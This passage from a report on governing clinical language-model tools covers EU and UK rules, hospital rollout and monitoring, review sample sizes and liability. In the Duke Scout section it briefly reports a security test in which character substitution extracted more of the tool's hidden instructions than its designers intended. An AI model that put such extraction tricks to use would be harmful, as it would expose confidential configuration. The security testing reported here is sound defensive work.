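European law has no equivalent of the American exemption. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, whether a doctor or a patient receives the output. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest class. The assistant that lists drugs with guideline passages could go on sale in the United States without review but would need a certificate in Europe. Hospitals that build a tool for their own use can sometimes rely on a separate, conditional exemption.

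The regulation comes closer than the American exemption to requiring evidence about intended users. Makers must reduce the risk of user error, taking into account users' knowledge, training and working conditions, and must support their claims with clinical data. But a clinical study of the device itself is compulsory mainly for implants and class III products, with some exceptions. For other devices, a maker can often combine existing data with a usability test, which doesn't have to measure whether people accept bad advice.

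The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for makers of high-risk AI, which includes AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body must assess. Makers must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it. The oversight rule explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that whoever oversees the system be able to remain aware of it. Makers therefore have to design against over-reliance, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to measure how often it still happens.

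These duties don't yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The duties may change again before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Any similar requirements would then have to come through device law. Supporters of the change want to spare makers two overlapping assessments. But medical devices would no longer be directly subject to the one provision that names automation bias, unless lawmakers wrote it into the device rules.

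### Risk management for an open-ended tool

The European device and AI rules and the FDA's two scales all depend on risk management. Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, a maker lists foreseeable hazards, estimates how likely and severe each one is, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Lenz sees the same logic in the discussion paper, because one scale measures supervision, which makes harm from a wrong output less likely, and the other measures how severe that harm would be.

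Daria Onitiu, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) that current risk management fits medical language models poorly. Their argument is plausible at each step of the standard method. A maker can list what might go wrong with an insulin pump because the pump does a few things in known ways, but a language model's hazards depend on what users ask it and what the patient's record leaves out. Most failures in the NHS study of medication reviews were failures of context, and a maker listing hazards in advance would think of false medical facts long before failures of this kind.

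The likelihood of harm is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how often the model errs, how the user words the question and whether anyone notices the mistake. The last two differ between a specialist clinic and an understaffed ward. Makers commonly count a clinician's review as a safeguard that reduces the risk, but they are guessing at the size of the reduction unless they have tested reviewers with planted errors.

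The method is still useful. A maker can shorten the list of hazards by restricting what the tool does, and both European device law and the standard require the maker to revise its assessment as users send in reports. These measures work best for narrow tools. For a general assistant, the first reliable list of hazards may come from watching people use it, which is another reason to study a tool with its intended users early, while few patients depend on it.

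### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

Great Britain still regulates medical devices largely under rules from 2002. These rules put much medical software in the lowest class, where makers declare their own compliance and no outside body checks the evidence. But they also cover some tools that American law does not. NHS England advised in its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes that products using generative AI to summarise a consultation are likely to be medical devices. The British rules are weak by Kostick-Quenet and Gerke's test, because a self-declaration can rest on very little evidence from users.

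The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, is working on replacements. Its AI Airlock programme supervises companies and NHS organisations as they try out ways of producing evidence for specific products, including a language model that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. In September 2025 the agency also set up a national commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The Airlock is well suited to working out what makes a good study with users, but it takes only a handful of products at a time and places no requirements on the others.

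In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance for governments, developers and healthcare providers on large multimodal models, which accept text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance warns about automation bias. It recommends that developers involve future users from the early stages of design and build models for well-defined tasks, and that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models for healthcare. The WHO also recommends that, after release, independent auditors examine models in large-scale use and publish the results separately for different groups of users, for example by age or disability.

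That last recommendation is closest to what Kostick-Quenet and Gerke want, because it covers effects on the people who use a model or receive care through it. But it applies after release, when many patients may already have been exposed. The guidance also has no legal force, and a government with few device reviewers would struggle to carry it out. In such countries, a published study from a comparable clinic may be the only evidence about users available before a tool is deployed.

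## Deciding to deploy and monitoring afterwards

Even in richer countries, hospital committees rarely find a trial that tested the product they are considering, in a hospital like theirs, with the model version they would receive. They still have to decide, and refusing a tool also carries a risk, because staff may use a public chatbot instead.

### Questions for the committee

The committee should first compare the task, users and model version in the published evidence with those it plans for. Suppose a US hospital wants a tool like AI Consult for its emergency department. The Kenyan trial was large, with 9,691 patients, but it tested primary care, its users were clinical officers with three years' training, and its model was a version of GPT-4o that newer models have surpassed. The hospital can learn from the trial that staff may leave sound advice unused, but it can't assume that the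 tool would be as safe, or help as little, in its own emergency department.

Where the existing evidence doesn't match the hospital's intended use, the hospital needs to test the model locally, with more effort where a mistake could do more harm. For treatment advice, a sensible minimum is to run the model on real cases without showing clinicians its output, then run a simulation in which clinicians see advice with planted errors. For an AI scribe, reviewers can compare signed notes with recordings. A small hospital can share this work with others that use the same product with the same settings.

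The committee must then decide who may use the tool. If only senior doctors took part in the test, the committee learns little from it about junior doctors or nurses, who may miss different errors. Training is a weak substitute for testing each group, since the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and were still misled by mistakes planted in a model's output.

Finally, the committee should decide what would make the hospital stop using the system. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing a failing system, which the hospital should also use if technical support ends, for example because the supplier goes out of business. It also suggests "sunset" clauses, under which a licence soon expires unless somebody validates the system again. A committee can put similar expiry dates on its own approvals.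 More than 100 organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan study, and with an expiry date they would at least have had to discuss whether to keep it.

Before the first patient is involved, the committee should have a short document that records:

1. the task, the departments and job titles with access, and any uses that are off limits;
2. the model version, its instructions, the sources it searches and how much of the record it receives;
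3. the published evidence, with every mismatch in task, users or version;
4. the local test results, including results for patient groups the published studies left out;
5. who reviews the output, how long they have, and what share of planted errors they caught;
6. one measure of benefit and one of harm, with figures from before the launch;
7. the results that would trigger a pause, the person who can order it, and how staff would work without the tool;
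8. the supplier's promise to announce updates, provide logs and report faults found at other hospitals;
9. the date on which the approval expires.

A hospital could reasonably pilot a tool for drafting letters while some of these entries are still incomplete, but it shouldn't let a tool advise on treatment without a local test and a way to switch the tool off.

### How many hospitals check their tools

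The best national figures on local testing cover predictive models, such as sepsis scores, rather than language models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey that included 1,752 hospitals with predictive models. They counted a hospital as carrying out a check if it used its own data to do so for most or all of its models.

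| Check on predictive models | Share of hospitals that use them |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% |
| Bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

A study of the previous year's survey found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Hospitals with less money and technical expertise did less evaluation, as did those that relied on outside developers. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 24% used only models from the company that supplied their record system. Hospitals that built their own models tested more, probably because building and testing models take similar skills, so the hospitals least able to find faults depend most on suppliers' claims.

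Hospitals that carried out all three checks were less likely to have generative AI in their record systems already (40%) than those that carried out only one (61%), though another 40% of the first group planned to have it within a year. Judging from Everson and colleagues' figures, about 23% of hospitals using both predictive and generative AI did none of the three checks consistently. These hospitals may still have tested their language models, because the survey asked only about checks on predictive models. But a hospital that doesn't check a sepsis score against its own records seems unlikely to have done the harder job of checking free text.

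Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The share using generative AI tools inside the record system roughly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Ambient documentation was the most common application, at 73% of hospitals, while 42% generated messages to patients and 34% generated discharge summaries. Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals had tested any of these tools.

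In a December 2025 survey, 84% of responding healthcare organisations had an AI governance committee, according to CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*. The existence of a committee doesn't show how many tools it has tested or whether it has ever refused one.

Committees may also find it harder to get information from suppliers. A recent US federal rule removed some of the AI disclosures required for certified record systems. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said on 30 October 2026 that it would keep providing its documentation and evaluation tools anyway. A hospital that wants to rely on such a promise should have it written into the contract.

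### What the Joint Commission asks for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training. The guidance recommends that hospitals ask suppliers how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they would validate it on a sample that represents the hospital. It also recommends that hospitals arrange to hear about updates that might call for an extra check.

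The guidance ties the frequency of checks to risk. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" need only periodic ones. This distinction is doubtful, because the next clinician will treat a diagnosis invented by an AI scribe as part of the patient's history. A hospital can follow the guidance and still check its AI scribes more closely if it judges their risk by what a wrong note could lead to.

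*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that the document leaves many details to healthcare organisations. The Coalition for Health AI has since released more detailed playbooks, and in 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on them. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey announced that it had become the first health network to earn the certification.

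The Joint Commission's AI certification covers a healthcare organisation, not its products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Officials told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need some kind of registry of their AI products and must track changes to them. The Joint Commission considered prescribing the membership of governance committees but decided against it because staff at some small hospitals hold several roles, with the chief operating officer also doing maintenance. This flexibility lets small hospitals take part, but two certified hospitals may test the same tool with very different rigour, so patients can learn little from a certificate about whether a particular tool works.

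### Expanding in random order

A staged rollout limits how many patients an unknown fault can reach. If the hospital randomizes the order of the rollout, it can also measure the tool's effect.

The hospital starts with a small pilot in one or a few departments, which may reveal that the software is too slow, can't read scanned letters or gets questions nobody expected. Griot and colleagues report that 28 physicians in nine specialties at the university hospital in Brussels tried the record assistant for a month and held 482 conversations with it before the hospital opened it to everyone. A pilot of this size can't show whether patients do better.

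The hospital expands the tool to its remaining departments through a stepped-wedge trial. It divides the departments into groups with a similar mix of patients and draws lots for the order in which the groups start. Every department records the same outcomes from before the first group starts until after the last group starts. Researchers can then compare, over the same weeks, departments that have the tool with those still waiting for it.

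Departments still waiting for the model provide a needed comparison, because care also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In the UCLA scribe trial, even the physicians without a scribe began to finish their notes faster.

A hospital with only four wards will get an unclear answer about the model's effects, because one unusual ward can skew the results. It can join a rollout with other hospitals, or measure something common, such as medication errors, and accept that it won't detect a change in deaths.

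The hospital should set its stopping rules before the pilot. It should pause the tool at once after certain events, such as a death that the tool's advice may have caused, or one patient's details appearing in another patient's answer. For less dramatic errors, it should set a numerical threshold for stopping. The hospital should also plan to withdraw a tool that does no good, even if the tool harms nobody, because reviewing its output takes time.

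Staff satisfaction is a poor basis for these decisions, because a tool can be popular and still meet the hospital's criteria for withdrawal. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that perceived workload, measured efficiency, adoption and safety did not consistently improve together. Output that was good on average could also contain serious errors.

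### Scout at Duke

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the staged rollout of a tool called Scout at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Scout answers questions about one patient's record and links every claim to its source. It doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment. Duke's innovation institute built Scout, runs it and wrote the study.

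| Stage | Dates | Who had access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised crossover trial | September to December 2025 | Participants in seven specialties | Tasks took 37.6% less time, and accuracy met a preset standard for being no worse |
| Limited launch | September 2025 to July 2026 | 213 early collaborators, then specialty groups and others who heard of it from colleagues | 867 people had used Scout by the end of this stage |
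| Security and oversight review | January to April 2026 | Limited launch continued | Several weaknesses found and fixed |
| System-wide access | From 9 July 2026 | 8,306 eligible accounts, after a course of about 11 minutes | 1,768 new users in 29 days |

Security testers tried to extract one patient's data while working in another's record, and failed. But they found that substituting characters could make Scout reveal more of its hidden instructions than its designers intended, and that nobody could independently verify its activity logs. The institute fixed the logging problem by sending every prompt and response to a separate hospital system. The security review began more than three months after staff started using Scout on patients' records under a research protocol. A hospital that copies Duke's approach would do better to finish the review before the pilot.

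In 11 months, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with Scout. Of the users who could be followed for long enough, 59.8% used it again in the month after their first and 45.9% used it in the sixth month. The median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August, partly because Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire record and replaced it with a two-year window.

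That change could matter as much as a new model. A doctor who asked about a patient's previous operations might have received a complete answer in May, but an answer in August that left out an operation from four years earlier. The committee's document should therefore state how much of the patient's record the model receives, and any change to that amount should trigger a retest. Yeh and colleagues did not reassess Scout's accuracy after the launch or measure patient outcomes.

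Duke ran its randomised trial before most staff had access, which few hospitals do. But all 8,306 accounts became eligible on the same day, so the wider launch had no comparison group. If Duke had opened access to departments in random order over two or three months, it could have learned whether the time savings lasted among ordinary users and whether anything changed for patients.

### What to monitor

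A hospital can't assume that a tool's maker is monitoring it after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The FDA has asked whether closer monitoring could justify requiring less evidence before sale. If it did require less, the lack of surveillance plans would be more serious.

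*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track the product's stability and hospitals track how safely it works in practice. It argues that complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own. Experience in Brussels supports this. Voluntary feedback fell there once use of the assistant became routine, and Griot and colleagues concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

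Monitoring starts with a log. For every answer, the hospital should store the model version, the question, the retrieved documents, the output and what the clinician did next. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a run of bad answers began with an update.

After each update, the hospital should rerun a fixed set of its own cases, which it keeps private so that the supplier can't tune the model to them. Reviewers need to compare the old and new answers case by case. If an update corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the total score stays the same, but one of the new mistakes may be dangerous. The hospital should also run each case several times, as in silent running.

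*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests organising monitoring by capability instead of by product. Predictive models are monitored on the assumption that each will perform worse as patients come to differ from those in its training data. A language model uses the same abilities for many tasks, so a fault in how it summarises could affect discharge letters, nursing handovers and referral notes at once. A hospital that finds such a fault in one tool should check every other tool that runs on the same model.

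Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override a tool's advice, but the count means little unless they also review the advice. In an invented example, two wards each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Right advice overridden | 20 | 90 |

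Two wards can each override 10% of a model's advice even if clinicians on ward A catch most of its mistakes and those on ward B do no better than chance. To tell the wards apart, reviewers have to judge samples of both accepted and overridden advice. A sudden change in the override rate is still a useful warning, particularly after an update.

Incident reports from many hospitals can reveal faults too rare for one hospital to recognise. The Joint Commission recommends that hospitals record AI errors and near misses in their existing safety systems and share them confidentially with an independent organisation. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A review in *Nature*, summarised by the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health, goes further and recommends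 central units that detect incidents across institutions and coordinate the response. Reports are much more useful if they name the underlying model, because differently branded products may use the same one.

### How many outputs to review

Serious errors should be rare, so reviewers have to read many outputs to find one. Suppose a tool makes a serious error once in 200 outputs. The chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no serious errors is then 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 598. The hospital would have to review 598 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error.

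| Serious errors | Outputs to review for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

As in silent running, finding no errors in a sample of 300 outputs is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs reviewed. In Duke's trial, a manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrications, which is still compatible with fabrication in about 1.6% of claims.

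These figures hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice 80% of them, the hospital needs to review 748 outputs instead of 598. At three minutes each, 598 outputs take about 30 hours to review. A hospital that reviews 50 a month would need a year to finish, and in any one month it would have a 22% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 200 outputs. It makes more sense to review several hundred outputs soon after the launch and after each major update, and fewer in between.

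Software can direct reviewers to the outputs most likely to contain serious errors. Suppose an automatic screen flags 5% of outputs, and these contain 60% of the serious errors. If one in 200 outputs overall contains a serious error, about 6% of the flagged outputs do, so reviewing 49 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The hospital still needs to review a random sample of the unflagged outputs, which contain the other 40% of serious errors.

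Heavy users' tasks can also dominate a random sample. At Duke, 527 people accounted for 59% of the tasks, so a random sample of 600 tasks would include about 354 of theirs and only 246 from the other 2,108 users. Less frequent users may know less about the tool's weaknesses, so a hospital should sample them separately.

Suppose a hospital will tolerate one serious error in 200 outputs, a rate of 0.5%. Its stopping rule could be to pause the tool if reviewers find seven or more serious errors in 600 outputs. If the true rate were 0.5%, this rule would trigger a pause only about 3% of the time. If the rate were 2%, it would do so about 95% of the time. But if the rate had doubled to 1%, the rule would miss the increase about 60% of the time. A hospital that needs to detect a doubling reliably must review more outputs or accept more false alarms.

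### Who is liable

In the United States, a clinician who gives negligent care can be liable for malpractice even if they relied on AI in good faith, according to CPI's article. Courts ask what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and following a computer's advice is not a defence in itself. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and many states also hold it responsible for its own failures, such as failing to maintain equipment properly.

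The maker's liability is less clear. Patients can sue over a defective design or a failure to warn, but courts developed these rules for products that don't change after sale and have not settled when software counts as a product. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a maker that adequately warns the clinician usually has no separate duty to warn the patient. The doctrine concerns warnings and doesn't excuse a defective design, so CPI goes too far in describing makers as "insulated" by it. It also fits poorly where a chatbot advises patients with no clinician in between.

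Suppose a tool recommends ten times the correct dose, a tired doctor approves it and the patient is harmed. The doctor's liability depends on whether a competent colleague would have noticed the error. The hospital may be liable for the doctor's negligence, and perhaps directly if it installed the tool without testing it or ignored earlier reports. The maker may be liable if it knew about the fault that caused the error and warned nobody. If the supplier had changed the model the week before, the doctor, hospital and maker would all need to know which version produced the dose. According to CPI's article, malpractice law hasn't dealt with this kind of complexity before, and Congress has passed no law to divide the responsibility.

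The way liability is divided gives clinicians, makers and hospitals uneven reasons to evaluate a tool. The clinician is the most exposed to liability but can't test a model alone. The maker knows the most about the model but can often defend itself by citing the warnings it gave and the clinician's approval of the advice. A hospital may worry that a patient's lawyer will use test results against it, especially if the test finds a fault and the hospital keeps using the tool.

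Hospitals also face a growing risk if they don't test. The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does. Federal law keeps certain reports to registered patient safety organisations confidential, which makes it safer to share incidents. This confidentiality doesn't extend to the patient's medical record.

Hospitals can use contracts to improve a supplier's incentives without waiting for the courts. A supplier that agrees to cover claims arising from unannounced updates has a financial reason to announce updates and to test them first. Large health systems are more likely to win such terms than small independent hospitals, which may have to negotiate as a group.
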